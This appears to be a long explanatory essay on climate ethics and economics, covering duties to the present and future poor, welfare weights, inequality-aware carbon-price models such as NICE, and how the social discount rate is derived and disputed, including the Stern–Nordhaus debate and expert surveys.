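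The line between luxury and necessity is not always clear, since a car may be a luxury in Paris and the only way to reach a hospital in rural Zambia. People also need energy rather than emissions. If somebody else paid for solar panels to run a village's lights and pumps, the village would no longer need to burn diesel.

Shue's distinction applies to people, not countries, so a rich family in Delhi can't defend its flights by pointing to the poverty of other Indians. This matters more now than it did in 1993. Differences between countries accounted for 62% of global inequality in carbon emissions in 1990 but only 36% in 2019, according to *Residential energy inequality and minimum energy requirements*. How to divide the costs among states is a separate problem.

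The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf turned a similar concern into an "anti-poverty principle" in *The Moral Challenge of Dangerous Climate Change* (2014). The principle forbids policies that set back the eradication of poverty by placing burdens on poor people, if another policy would spare them. It covers burdens from climate change and from the policies meant to limit it.

Moellendorf's principle would rule out raising fuel prices in Malawi if taxing wealthy Europeans could cut emissions by as much. It would also support the complaint, described in CORE Econ's *Climate justice*, that rich countries are "kicking away the ladder" when they ask poor ones to develop without cheap fossil fuels. But the principle protects the future poor as well as the present poor, so it does not determine which group should come first when every available policy hurts one or the other.

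### Whether the study of catastrophe serves a wealthy few

Some critics think that research on existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, reflects the concerns of rich people in rich countries. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out that most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that billionaires and millionaires provide a disproportionate share of its funding. Cremer and Kemp trace the field's most influential ideas to total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism, the view that people should explore going beyond human biology.

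These ideas affect what counts as a disaster. Under Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable living without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put such a future in the same category as a nuclear war that ends humanity. They accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but think it is dangerous for a small minority to have so much influence over choices that affect everyone.

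This criticism weakens the case for spending money to secure a technologically advanced future, but it barely affects the earlier estimate of $80,000 per life, which counts only people a catastrophe would kill. Cremer and Kemp welcome the study of human extinction and want researchers to separate it from theories about which futures are best.

Defenders of spending to prevent catastrophes can add that the poor are most at risk from them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argues that poverty and unequal health care leave people more exposed to disasters, and that injustice slows recovery. It also warns that elites often design protections to serve themselves. A vaccine stockpile that only rich countries can use would do little for people in Niger, even if it reduced the worldwide death toll.

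Schmidt and Barrett suggest that fair institutions may protect the future too. A government that exists to enrich a corrupt elite is likely to deal badly with a pandemic, and it can last, because people who grow rich by extracting resources can use the money to stay in power. If so, replacing such governments with better ones would help people now and later. But this is a reason to reform institutions rather than give out cash, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best way to help the poor were also the best way to prevent a catastrophe.

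### Schelling's question

In the 1980s and 1990s, the American economist Thomas Schelling asked why people in rich countries would make sacrifices for the descendants of people they were doing so little to help. Tol (2026) calls this the Schelling Paradox in *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling*. Schelling also doubted that cutting emissions was the best way to help those descendants, a view Tol calls the Schelling Conjecture.

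The paradox depends on who would benefit. In *What Makes Greenhouse Sense?* (2005), Schelling argued that nearly all the harm from climate change would fall on the descendants of people now living in developing countries. Farming, forestry and fishing made up no more than 3% of the American economy. If the cost of their products doubled over sixty or seventy years, Americans would still become twice as rich, but in 2067 instead of 2065. In many developing countries, though, farming made up a third or half of the economy.

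Schelling (2000), in *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, compared cutting emissions to a foreign aid programme. Rich countries would bear the costs for at least the first fifty years, and the benefits would go to countries that were still poor. He thought pure time preference was irrelevant because it concerns when people enjoy their own consumption, while cutting emissions would mean one group paying to benefit another.

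If cutting emissions is a form of foreign aid, the recipients might want the aid sooner. In an article for Econlib, Schelling imagined rich countries spending $200 billion a year on cutting emissions to benefit developing countries fifty years later. He expected those countries to ask for the money immediately, to help them develop. Their descendants would probably be richer and need the money less.

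Schelling also thought development was the best defence against a changing climate. He compared Singapore, which had almost no malaria, with Malaysia, where the disease was still serious. The two countries have the same climate and are a kilometre apart, but Singapore could afford to control mosquitoes and treat the sick. Development also moves people out of farming and into work that depends less on the weather.

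However, Schelling's examples mostly involve gradual warming. He recognised that the collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet could raise the sea by about twenty feet, and that dikes could not save much of Bangladesh. Growth would not protect people from such losses.

### What a dollar is worth to different people

Economists can make Schelling's question more precise with welfare weights, which are multipliers that count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. They depend on the elasticity η from the Ramsey rule. If the person paying consumes $50,000 a year and the person receiving consumes c, a dollar to the recipient has the weight

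(50,000 ÷ c)^η.

With η at 1.25 and no pure time preference, the weights are:

| Who gains or loses a dollar | Yearly consumption | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Poor person now | $1,000 | 133 |
| Her descendant after a century of 2% growth | $7,240 | 11 |
| Person paying | $50,000 | 1 |
| Affluent person now | $200,000 | 0.18 |
| Payer's descendant after a century of 2% growth | $362,000 | 0.08 |

The last row gives a reason not to pay for the benefit of rich descendants, since a dollar of benefit to them is worth only eight cents to the person paying. Anyone who accepts this reasoning should also be willing to give a dollar to the person in the first row. Project Syndicate's *Saved by Taxes* (2006) makes this point about critics of climate policy who argued that people today needed $70 more than the richer people of 2100 would need $500. By the same reasoning, governments should tax the rich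 world $500 whenever this would add as little as $70 to incomes in poor countries.

The second row counts against using growth as an excuse for ignoring climate change altogether. The poor person's descendant is seven times as rich as she is, but a dollar of harm to that descendant still counts 11 times as much as a dollar taken from the person paying. That weight would be 38 if growth were only 1% a year, and 133 if the family's consumption did not grow at all.

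A higher η usually weakens the case for cutting emissions, because it gives less weight to benefits for richer people. But it strengthens the case when the victims are poorer than the people who pay. Raising η from 1.25 to 2 cuts the weight for the payer's descendant from 0.08 to 0.02 and increases the weight for the poor person's descendant from 11 to 48. Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues discuss this possibility under the name "Schelling reversal" in *The Comparative Importance for Optimal Climate Policy of Discounting, Inequalities, and Catastrophes*.

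It would be inconsistent to use η to discount benefits to rich descendants but ignore it when comparing rich and poor people today. One proposal for UK policy would use the same η for both, but many climate models ignore it when comparing regions. They use "Negishi weights", which multiply each region's welfare by a number that rises with its wealth, so that a dollar counts the same everywhere. In the example above, the welfare of the person on $50,000 would get 133 times as much weight as that of the person on $1,000.

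Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, explains that modellers adopted these weights partly because a model with equal weights would recommend huge transfers from rich regions to poor ones, which they considered politically unrealistic. Lang instead ruled out such transfers directly and gave everyone's welfare equal weight. This raised the best uniform carbon price for 2025 by about 15%. When prices could differ between regions, they went up in rich countries and down in poor ones, and total emissions fell by 21%.

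Giving more weight to what poor countries spend on cutting emissions could have lowered the recommended carbon price. In Lang's simulations, the price rose because Africa's vulnerability to warming and its fast-growing population outweighed that cost. The best carbon price for Africa was more than twice the best price for the United States.

### Climate models with rich and poor people in every region

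Lang's model treats everyone in a region as if they consumed the regional average, so a street trader in Lagos and a Nigerian oil executive count as equally rich. *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, 2015) introduced NICE, the first well-known model to distinguish rich and poor within a region. NICE is based on RICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate, but divides the population of each of RICE's 12 regions into fifths by income.

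They then shared out each region's climate damage using a number, ξ, that sets how damage varies with income. When ξ is 1, everyone loses the same percentage of income. When it is 0, everyone loses the same number of dollars, and when it is −1, someone with a tenth of another person's income loses ten times as many dollars.

Dennig and colleagues illustrate this with two equally large groups, whose members earn $4,000 and $40,000. Damage of 5% costs one person from each group $2,200 between them. Using their value of 2 for η, the loss of welfare can be calculated for each way of dividing the damage:

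| ξ | Poorer person loses | Richer person loses | Total loss of welfare (ξ = 1 counts as 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 (5%) | $2,000 (5%) | 1 |
| 0.6 | $442 (11%) | $1,758 (4.4%) | 2.2 |
| 0 | $1,100 (27.5%) | $1,100 (2.75%) | 6.6 |
| −1 | $2,000 (50%) | $200 (0.5%) | 17 |

The same $2,200 of damage can therefore be 17 times as bad if most of it falls on the poorer person.

In the full model, dividing people into fifths made little difference to the best carbon price when ξ was 1. The price was clearly higher when ξ was 0. When ξ was −1, it was about as high as in the original model with Nicholas Stern's assumptions (a δ of 0.1% and an η of 1), even though Dennig and colleagues had kept Nordhaus's values of 1.5% and 2. Who suffers the damage could thus matter as much as the discounting values that Stern and Nordhaus have long disputed.

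The model also showed that some people could gain nothing from economic growth. With ξ at −1, the poorest fifth of people in Africa grew no richer, even under the carbon price that was best if everyone was assumed to have their region's average income. "We need to stop thinking that future generations will be uniformly rich," said the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who worked on the study, in Princeton University's *More aggressive climate policies are needed to save the future poor* (2015).

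In 2015, researchers had little evidence about the value of ξ. *Climate change impacts on the within-country income distributions* (2024) puts it at about 0.6, which means that poorer people lose fewer dollars than richer people but a larger share of their income. *Climate shocks and the distribution of income and wealth* (2026) cites an estimate that warming between 1980 and 2016 increased global income inequality by about 4%, mainly by slowing income growth for the lowest earners.

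If 0.6 is roughly right, the carbon price should be higher than Nordhaus's, but the case in which it matches Stern's is too extreme. In the two-person example, the welfare loss is 2.2 times, rather than 17 times, what it would be if damage were proportional to income. The poor in some countries may still lose far more than a world average indicates.

Government policy also affects the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. *The social cost of carbon and inequality* finds that this value tends to rise worldwide if even one country fails to compensate its poor households for disproportionate damage. With η at 2, inequality can make the value more than four times as high as it would be under equality, according to VoxEU's summary of the research.

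Belfiori, Carroll and Hur (2026), in *Unequal Climate Policy in an Unequal World*, reach the opposite conclusion, that inequality lowers the best rate for a uniform carbon tax if the government cannot move money between households. In their model, rich and poor households can buy different mixes of goods, and a carbon tax takes a larger share of income from people who spend more of it on fuel. Dennig and colleagues assumed that everyone pays for emissions cuts in proportion to income, and acknowledged that the best carbon price would be lower if the poor paid more than that. The disagreement is therefore largely about who pays, which governments can change by refunding the tax.

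Young-Brun, Dennig and colleagues (2025) study such refunds in *Within-country inequality and the shaping of a just global climate policy*. Their version of NICE covers 179 countries, divides each into tenths by income and sets ξ at 0.6. They fix the goal of limiting warming to 2 °C and compare ways of reaching it, so they do not calculate a new best carbon price.

In one scheme, governments collect a uniform carbon tax and share the revenue equally among everyone in the world. The poorer half of people in low-income countries gain about $430 each in 2030, while the poorer half in rich countries lose slightly. In a second scheme, the tax first pays for all climate damage in low-income countries, and each country refunds the rest to its own people. The poorer half in low-income countries then gain about $190 each, and the poorer half in rich countries also gain. Compensating for the damage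 costs about $100 billion in 2030, or 5% of the tax revenue.

These results assume that governments can deliver the refunds at almost no cost, which is optimistic in countries where many people have no bank account. Still, *The Equity and Efficiency of Carbon Taxation* (Méjean, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) compares several models and also finds that ambitious climate policy with suitable refunds can raise the consumption of the poorest households in many regions.

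### How far the present and future poor compete

In Young-Brun and colleagues' results for 2030, most of the gain from the refund schemes comes from the money people receive, and much less from the damage they avoid. This does not show that cutting emissions is the best way to help the poor. Schelling could reply that rich countries should simply send the money.

Suppose a government can either give $100 to someone living on $1,000 a year or spend it on avoiding a tonne of emissions. With η at 1.25, a dollar is worth about 12 times as much to that person as to a descendant living on $7,240. Avoiding the tonne therefore does more good only if it saves people at the descendant's income more than $1,190 of damage. That threshold falls to $345 if the damage comes after fifty years, when the family is living on about $2,690, and to $100 if the family never gets richer.

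How much the poorest people's incomes will grow is therefore crucial, and researchers can't infer it from average growth. They would also need to know how much damage a tonne of emissions does to people at each income level, including damage from unlikely disasters. The global estimate of 0.6 is a start, but separate estimates for the poorest countries would be much more useful.

Another unknown is how long the benefits of aid last. If $100 spent on schooling or clean water makes a family permanently richer, it also helps their descendants, and may protect them from climate change better than a slightly cooler world would. Long-term studies could follow families that received aid and compare how they cope with droughts and floods. Tol complains that economists have been "unable or unwilling" to answer Schelling's questions. He thinks a proper comparison is possible but would be hard, because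 different people, working at different scales, decide how to cut emissions and how to adapt to warming.

Dennig and colleagues tested whether redistribution could replace stricter climate policy. They found that bringing the best carbon price with ξ at 0 back down to Nordhaus's level would take a 65% tax on consumption in every region, with the proceeds shared equally within the region. Transfers from rich regions to poor ones could not do it at any size. This shows that realistic redistribution would not remove the need to cut emissions, but not whether the next $100 would do more good if spent on redistribution or on cutting emissions. The transfers in their model also pay for consumption rather than the development that Schelling had in mind.

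Where the money comes from may matter most. If a rich country uses its aid budget to cut emissions, today's poor pay to help the future poor. If it taxes luxury emissions instead, it can help both. The largest losses then fall on groups such as the richest tenth of people in high-income countries, who would each lose about $1,800 in 2030, or less than 2% of their consumption, if the world shared the revenue equally.

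### A little money or a little more safety

The $100 billion is a fixed sum, so the three uses do compete. Divided equally among the 824 million people in extreme poverty, it would give each about $121, or 12% of what someone on $1,000 a year consumes. If the earlier estimate is right, governments could instead spend it on preventing catastrophe and reduce each person's risk of death by about one in 6,600.

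Someone who consumes $1,000 a year would prefer the lower risk only if she valued her own life at about $800,000, or 800 years of her consumption. Few people who consume $50,000 a year would give up $6,000, the same share of a year's consumption, for such a small reduction in risk.

In practice, governments could not find everyone in extreme poverty. If this makes the money only a quarter as effective, as the World Bank's estimates suggest, it is worth about $30 to each poor person. Anyone who values her life at more than 200 years of consumption would then be better off with the lower risk. Someone on $50,000 might well pay $1,500 for the same reduction in risk. But people who are short of food have less to spare for safety, and the estimate of the risk is much less reliable than the evidence that cash helps.

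Emissions cuts do less for today's poor because many of the benefits come late in the century. Adapting to climate change is a better use of this budget, since improved wells and sturdier houses help people now and may last for decades. Rich countries provided only $28 billion of public money for adaptation in developing countries in 2022, and CORE Econ cites estimates that a further $187 billion to $359 billion a year is needed.

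A government that puts today's poor first should therefore spend most of the $100 billion on cash, health care and adaptation, and pay for emissions cuts by taxing the rich. It should reconsider if it finds better evidence that the money could prevent a catastrophe. If the money reduced the risk by twice as much, the added safety would be worth as much as the $30 to someone who valued her life at 100 years of consumption, and many of the world's poorest people might choose the safety.

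## How the discount rate turns ethical choices into a number

People who disagree about what the living owe to the future may still have to agree on a budget. A finance ministry comparing a flood barrier with a hospital needs to know how much a benefit in 2126 is worth today. It usually calculates this using a single percentage, the social discount rate (r). Many economists derive r from the Ramsey rule, the formula that gave the best saving rate in the earlier utilitarian model.

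### Deriving the Ramsey rule

If a government takes a dollar from the average person this year, how much more than a dollar must it return to the average person next year to leave total welfare unchanged?

If welfare counts equally this year and next, and average consumption stays the same, an extra dollar does as much good in either year. Spending a dollar this year is worthwhile if it returns at least a dollar next year, so the discount rate is zero.

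If people get richer, an extra dollar next year does less good than one today. With η at 2, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, so 2% growth cuts it to 1/1.02², or about 96% of its value today. For each dollar the government spends now, it must therefore return about $1.04 next year to do as much good. The extra 4% is η times the growth rate, g.

A government that also gives next year's welfare less weight because it comes later must return more still. With δ at 1.5%, the sum rises to about $1.055. Adding the two parts gives the Ramsey rule:

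r = δ + ηg.

Both parts of the discount rate compound over time. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, people in a century will consume 7.2 times as much as people do today. If η, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, is 2, that dollar will be worth about 1/52 as much to them as to people today. A δ of 1.5%, the yearly discount applied to welfare only because it comes later, divides its value by another 4.4, so a dollar in 2126 counts for less than half a cent today.

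### Two ethical inputs and a forecast

Choosing δ and η takes ethical judgment. Growth, g, is a forecast, and in time the economy will show whether it was right.

Philosophers have mostly argued about δ, but Mintz-Woo points out that η usually has more effect on the rate, because it multiplies growth. Economists usually put δ between 0 and 1.5% and η between 0.5 and 4. If growth is 2%, the discount rate varies by 7 percentage points across the range of η, but by only 1.5 across the range of δ.

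Different values of η can also represent very different moral theories. At zero, an extra dollar counts the same whoever receives it, so only the total matters. As η rises without limit, only the worst-off generation counts. Someone who cares a lot about inequality will therefore discount the future heavily if she expects later generations to be richer.

If she expects them to be poor, the same concern works in the other direction. Suppose war or climate damage makes average consumption shrink by 1% a year. With δ at 0.5% and η at 1.5, the rate is

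r = 0.5% + 1.5 × (−1%) = −1%.

At a discount rate of about -1% a year, $1 million of damage in 100 years has a present value of about $2.7 million. The rate is negative because the people who suffer the damage will be much poorer than people today.

Growth in average consumption can hide the loss of particular things, as well as losses to particular people. If woodland becomes scarcer while incomes rise, a walk in the woods becomes more valuable. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend raising the estimated value of such benefits instead of giving environmental projects a lower discount rate. If the value of a visit rises by 2% a year and r is 3%, each year of delay reduces its present value by only about 1%. This method seems better because anyone can check the claim about scarcity separately from the discount rate.

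### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these inputs began in 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the UK government. It called for fast, deep cuts in emissions. According to Kemp and Van Doren (2025), in *How Should We Value the Future?*, Stern used a δ of 0.1% and expected growth of 1.3%. With η at 1, his discount rate was

0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%.

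The American economist William Nordhaus replied the same year. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that the case for immediate, drastic action depended on a discount rate close to zero. His own baseline rate was 5.5%, or roughly

1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%.

At Stern's rate, $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today, about 53 times the roughly $4,700 it is worth at Nordhaus's rate. Rates between the two also produce very different values, about $138,000 at 2% and $52,000 at 3%.

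Changing Stern's inputs to Nordhaus's one at a time shows where the gap comes from:

| Inputs | Discount rate | Present value of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's values | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Raise δ from 0.1% to 1.5% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Also raise η from 1 to 2 | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Also raise g from 1.3% to 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Each change adds about 1.4 points. The split depends partly on the order in which the changes are made, but a good part of the disagreement was about how fast the economy would grow, which is not an ethical question.

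Stern's annual 0.1% represented the risk of human extinction, which comes to about 10% over a century. Mintz-Woo argues that this reasoning should give a higher figure, because events short of extinction can also stop a policy from working.

Nordhaus objected to Stern's method with a thought experiment, which the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern* quotes. Scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. Nordhaus calculated that Stern's method would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption now to remove it, a result he found "completely absurd".

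The sum is so large because η is 1. The damage grows with the economy, and the ηg part of the discount rate exactly cancels that growth. That leaves only the 0.1%, at which a permanent yearly loss is worth 1,000 times one year's loss. Delaying the start of the loss until 2200 reduces this by less than a fifth. A simple calculation gives about 8% of a year's output, which is less than Nordhaus's figure but still a lot to pay to avoid such slight damage.

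However, nearly half of that 8% comes from losses more than a thousand years away. The example gives a good reason to doubt that anyone can fix a problem forever with a single payment, but a much weaker reason to care less about people in 2126.

Other economists took positions between the two. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's very low rate but thought economists were much less sure which rate to use than they usually admitted.

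### Ethics or market returns

Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to choose a rate. Stern started from what he thought was fair, an approach economists call "prescriptive". Nordhaus took a "descriptive" approach and wanted the rate to match the returns people earn in markets. In an ideal economy the two methods would give the same rate, but taxes, missing markets and other distortions make the results differ.

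Opportunity cost is the best argument for using market returns. Kemp and Van Doren imagine that climate change will do $100 trillion of damage in 100 years, and that spending $10 trillion now would prevent it. If that money could instead earn 3% a year, it would grow to $192 trillion, enough to compensate everyone harmed and leave $92 trillion over. Future people would do better if the living invested the money. At a 2% return it would grow to only $72 trillion, and prevention would be better. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide how much future people matter.

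A government that ignores market returns can also end up with strange policies. Freeman and Groom describe a ten-year bond that pays £4 a year and sells for about £92, a yield of 5%. A government that discounts at 3.5% would value the bond at about £104, so by its own method it should buy back as much of its debt as it can, and perhaps nationalise every private company too.

Nordhaus also objected on political grounds that Stern was imposing his own values on the world from the position of an imaginary global planner, "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". Market returns at least reflect the choices of millions of people.

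Defenders of the prescriptive approach reply, much as Parfit did, that this works only if someone actually pays the victims. No existing market can keep money safely invested for a century, and Heal, Kaufman and Millner (2023), in *Discounting the Distant Future*, find it hard to believe that the people most harmed by climate change will ever be compensated. If a government did set up a protected fund for people in 2126, the case for using the fund's rate of return would be much stronger.

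Market rates are also poor evidence of what people think they owe to the unborn. Someone who borrows to take a holiday this year instead of next shows that she is impatient about her own pleasures, but she may still think her great-grandchildren matter as much as she does. Heal and colleagues argue that the descriptive approach confuses this impatience with a belief that later generations matter less. The great-grandchildren would gain most from a low rate, but they cannot influence market rates because they cannot lend, borrow or bid.

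Poor people also have little influence on market rates, because they save little. Kemp and Van Doren note that including them might push the rate up, since they need money now, while including future people would push it down. Nobody can tell from the market rate alone which correction should be larger.

One possible reply is that a democratic government should represent only the living, so future people should count only as much as voters want them to. Heal and colleagues think this view of government's purpose is too narrow. Even if it were right, voters might be willing to pay more for the future through a shared policy than their personal saving suggests.

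Market yields can lead to different discount rates. Kemp and Van Doren report that the Biden administration's 2% rate and Nordhaus's more recent 4.5% both started from the same US Treasury yields. In Britain on 31 March 2026, yields after inflation ranged from −0.48% on bonds maturing in two and a half years to 2.17% on those maturing in 25 years. For much of the late 2010s and early 2020s, they were negative. A government that used those negative yields as its discount rate would have counted damage in the distant future as worse than the same damage today. Freeman and Groom attribute the negative yields largely to central-bank purchases and pension rules, which have nothing to do with what people owe future generations.

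Economists can allow for opportunity cost without putting it into the discount rate. Several respondents to Freeman and Groom's request for views recommend a "shadow price of capital", which counts lost investment as an extra cost. Suppose a dollar of private investment would pay five cents a year forever, and people would spend that income as they received it. At a discount rate of 2%, the income is worth $2.50, so each dollar of investment that a project displaces counts as a $2.50 cost.

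On these assumptions, it is worth giving up about $55,000 of investment to prevent $1 million of damage 100 years from now. Discounting at 5% would give only $7,600. The lower figure is right if people would reinvest all the income for a century, but few would. The shadow price is the better method because analysts who use it have to consider what would otherwise have happened to the money.

Freeman and Groom suggest a compromise. They think that the right rate is a matter of social welfare, but that any estimate of it contains errors, which market returns can help correct. In their model, the best estimate is a weighted average of the welfare estimate and market returns, unless the welfare estimate is perfect or the market contains no relevant information. They admit that nobody can calculate the weights, because nobody observes the true rate. Market evidence seems most useful for estimating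 growth, which investors have good reason to forecast carefully. It is much less useful for δ, since even a perfect measurement of savers' impatience would not settle whether a government should share it.

### Why uncertainty can lower the long-run rate

Suppose economists think the right discount rate is either 1% or 5%, with equal probability. A decision depends on the average of the present values at those two rates. Over long periods, this is very different from the present value at 3%, the average rate.

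At 1%, $1 million in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today. At 5% it is worth about $7,600. The average is about $189,000, more than three times the $52,000 that a 3% rate would give. A single rate of about 1.7% would produce the same result, and the equivalent rate keeps falling as the delay grows:

| Years until the benefit | Equivalent single rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.96% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 2.1% |
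| 100 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 1.3% |
| 500 | 1.1% |

The rate falls because, over centuries, the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average. Weitzman published this result in 1998. Freeman and Groom explain that the equivalent rate moves towards the lowest rate anyone considers possible.

The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the same reasoning seems to lead to the opposite conclusion when applied to future values. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to $2.70 at 1% a year and to about $131 at 5%. The average is $67, which corresponds to growth of 4.3% a year. The equivalent rate therefore rises with time when we average future values, instead of falling as it does when we average present values.

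Comparing welfare instead of money resolves the problem. A century of 5% returns would probably leave people rich, so an extra dollar would do them little good. A century of 1% returns would probably leave them poorer, so an extra dollar would help them more. The low-return case therefore deserves more weight, which supports Weitzman's conclusion.

However, this works only if low or high growth lasts. In the example, whichever rate turns out to be right applies for the whole century. If the rate were instead 1% or 5% at random each year, years with high and low rates would mostly cancel out. The present value would be about $54,000, and the equivalent rate would stay at 2.96% however long the delay.

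The main factual question about declining discount rates is how long slow growth tends to last. Freeman and Groom find that, from 1948 to 2024, one year's growth in British consumption barely predicted the next year's. The correlation was 0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance, which suggests that the rate should fall only slowly. But 77 years of data is too short a record to show much about changes that take a century. Freeman and Groom still support a declining rate, and note that an expected slowdown in growth would be a separate reason for one.

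It also matters whether economists are uncertain about facts or disagree about ethics. Weitzman later applied the same averaging to the rates that different experts recommended. If half of them favour 1% and half favour 5%, the 1% rate accounts for 98% of the average present value of a benefit 100 years away. This weighting makes sense if the experts are making rival forecasts, but it is much harder to defend as a fair compromise between two moral views.

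A government could also make δ fall with time, perhaps because it thinks people may discount their own future but not other people's. As with discounting for kinship, later governments might then reverse earlier plans. In an example from Freeman and Groom, δ is 0.5% for 30 years and zero after that. The government prefers a project that pays £125 in 50 years to one that pays £100 in 40. Thirty years later, its successors apply the same rule from their own date. They value the £125 project at about £76 and the £100 project at about £78, so they would have chosen the second. Uncertainty about growth can also change plans, but only when people learn something new.

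### When a catastrophe changes growth itself

The Ramsey rule assigns every dollar gained or lost the same value as one extra dollar to a person with the expected level of consumption. This works for small projects but not for large losses, because people become poorer as they lose money, and each further dollar lost hurts them more than the last.

With η at 2, the true loss of welfare exceeds the Ramsey estimate by these amounts:

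| Share of consumption lost | True loss compared with the Ramsey estimate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

For huge benefits, ordinary discounting errs in the opposite direction and overstates their value. Freeman and Groom consider a project that gives everyone £10,000 in ten years, when they would otherwise consume about £30,500. With δ at 0.5%, η at 2 and growth at 2%, ordinary discounting implies that the project is worth about £6,400 per person today. A full comparison of welfare with and without the project gives only about £4,000.

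An official who bases her discount rate on 2% growth when she values protection against a nuclear war is assuming that the war will not happen. Suppose that in 50 years people will be 2.7 times as rich as today, or half as rich as today if there is a catastrophe. With η at 2, a dollar's worth of stored food would be 29 times as valuable after the catastrophe as in the prosperous world. If the official discounts the food at the prosperous world's rate, she will badly undervalue it, even if she has the probability of war right.

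For this reason, Freeman and Groom recommend a lower rate for projects that are useful mainly in disasters, such as protection against pandemics. A lower rate helps with small projects of this kind, but not with a policy that could determine whether the disaster happens. To assess such a policy, analysts need to describe the possible futures, estimate how likely each one is with and without the policy, and compare people's welfare directly. They also need a view on the value of future lives, because the Ramsey rule takes the number of people as given.

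Most public projects are far too small for this to matter. Freeman and Groom calculate that, with η at 2, ordinary discounting overvalues a project by more than 10% only if its benefits exceed 5.6% of consumption. For Britain that would be around £77 billion a year. (They write "trillion", but their figures give billion.) A new railway's benefits would be much smaller than that, but a war or a severe pandemic could easily have effects that large.

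### Deciding without an agreed rate

The simplest response to disagreement is to report results at several rates. This would be one way for governments to be open about the ethical choices behind their figures, as Kemp and Van Doren want. Freeman and Groom oppose it because they think officials working on individual projects will not know what to do with several answers, and that different departments will use them inconsistently. They want the Treasury to choose one rate for each length of time and type of risk.

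Consistency is a good reason to have a standard rate for routine decisions. But ministers should know if a major climate policy passes at 2% and fails at 3%, because they are then making an ethical choice, even if they don't realise it.

Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, describes a way to choose a policy without settling on a discount rate. In a 2022 study, he, DeCanio and Sanstad assumed only that the right rate lies somewhere in the range economists have used. They then looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy would have done.

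Kemp and Van Doren's example can illustrate the method. Suppose that $10 trillion would prevent all of the $100 trillion of damage in 100 years, and add a third option that prevents half of it for $3 trillion. The table gives the regret for each policy in trillions of dollars:

| Policy | Regret if the rate is 1.4% | Regret if the rate is 5.5% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 14.9 | 0 | 14.9 |
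| Prevent half | 5.5 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Prevent all | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The method selects preventing half the damage because that policy can never turn out very badly, although it is not the best policy at either rate. Using the method does not require estimating how likely each rate is to be right.

People must still agree on the range, which can matter as much as agreeing on a rate. If someone insists on including 0.1%, the regret from preventing half the damage rises to $38 trillion, and the method selects preventing all of it. Manski also acknowledges that the 2022 study measured welfare by total world output, ignoring how it was distributed. Freeman and Groom call such methods theoretically robust but highly complex and largely untested in practice. They would use these methods only in the few cases where nobody can sensibly estimate probabilities.

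Another option is to vote on δ. Heal and colleagues describe a model in which people vote repeatedly, anticipating the results of later votes, and the outcome is the median opinion. No expert's view counts for more than anyone else's, but only the living can vote. In 2018, Feng and Ke tried to correct for this by including the preferences of every generation. According to Heal and colleagues, this method leads to a lower δ than any of the individual ethical theories now under discussion would recommend. People who expected a compromise might reasonably reject a number that none of them had proposed.

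### What would settle each input

Better evidence could improve estimates of growth more than any other input to the discount rate. Economists can check old long-run forecasts against what happened, study how long slumps last in many countries, and make separate forecasts for the poorest people. They should also publish the chance of very low or negative growth along with the average forecast, because bad outcomes strongly influence the long-run rate.

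Only part of the choice of η is factual. Surveys and studies of behaviour can help show how quickly the benefit of extra income falls as people get richer, but not how much extra priority worse-off people should have. But anyone who proposes a value for η can check whether they would also accept it for transfers between rich and poor people alive today.

The choice of δ depends on the arguments about impartiality and special ties, so no measurement could settle it. Governments can at least follow Broome and deal with extinction risk and limits on sacrifice separately, so that δ reflects only whatever preference for earlier people remains. A legislature could then debate that preference and vote on it openly.

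How much market returns matter depends on where the money comes from and what happens to it. Economists can study whether a carbon tax mainly reduces consumption or investment, and include any lost investment in the tax's cost. A government that says it would be better to invest now and compensate people in 2126 should also say who will hold the money until then and what will stop later governments from spending it.

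## Which discount rates experts recommend and governments use

Officials usually take their discount rate from government guidance, which is based partly on what experts recommend. Most of the economists and philosophers in recent surveys would accept about 2%, but the British and American governments both use higher rates.

### What the surveys found

In 2001 Weitzman published a survey of more than 2,000 economists, who recommended an average discount rate of about 4%. He asked each for a single rate, so nobody could tell whether a person who answered 6% expected fast growth or cared little about later generations.

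Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked about each part of the rate separately. They contacted 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, and a little under a third gave numerical answers:

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Elasticity (η) | 1 | 1.35 |
| Growth (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% |

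The recommended rates ran from 0 to 10%. But the survey also asked for the lowest and highest rates each person would be comfortable recommending, and 77% gave a range that included 2%.

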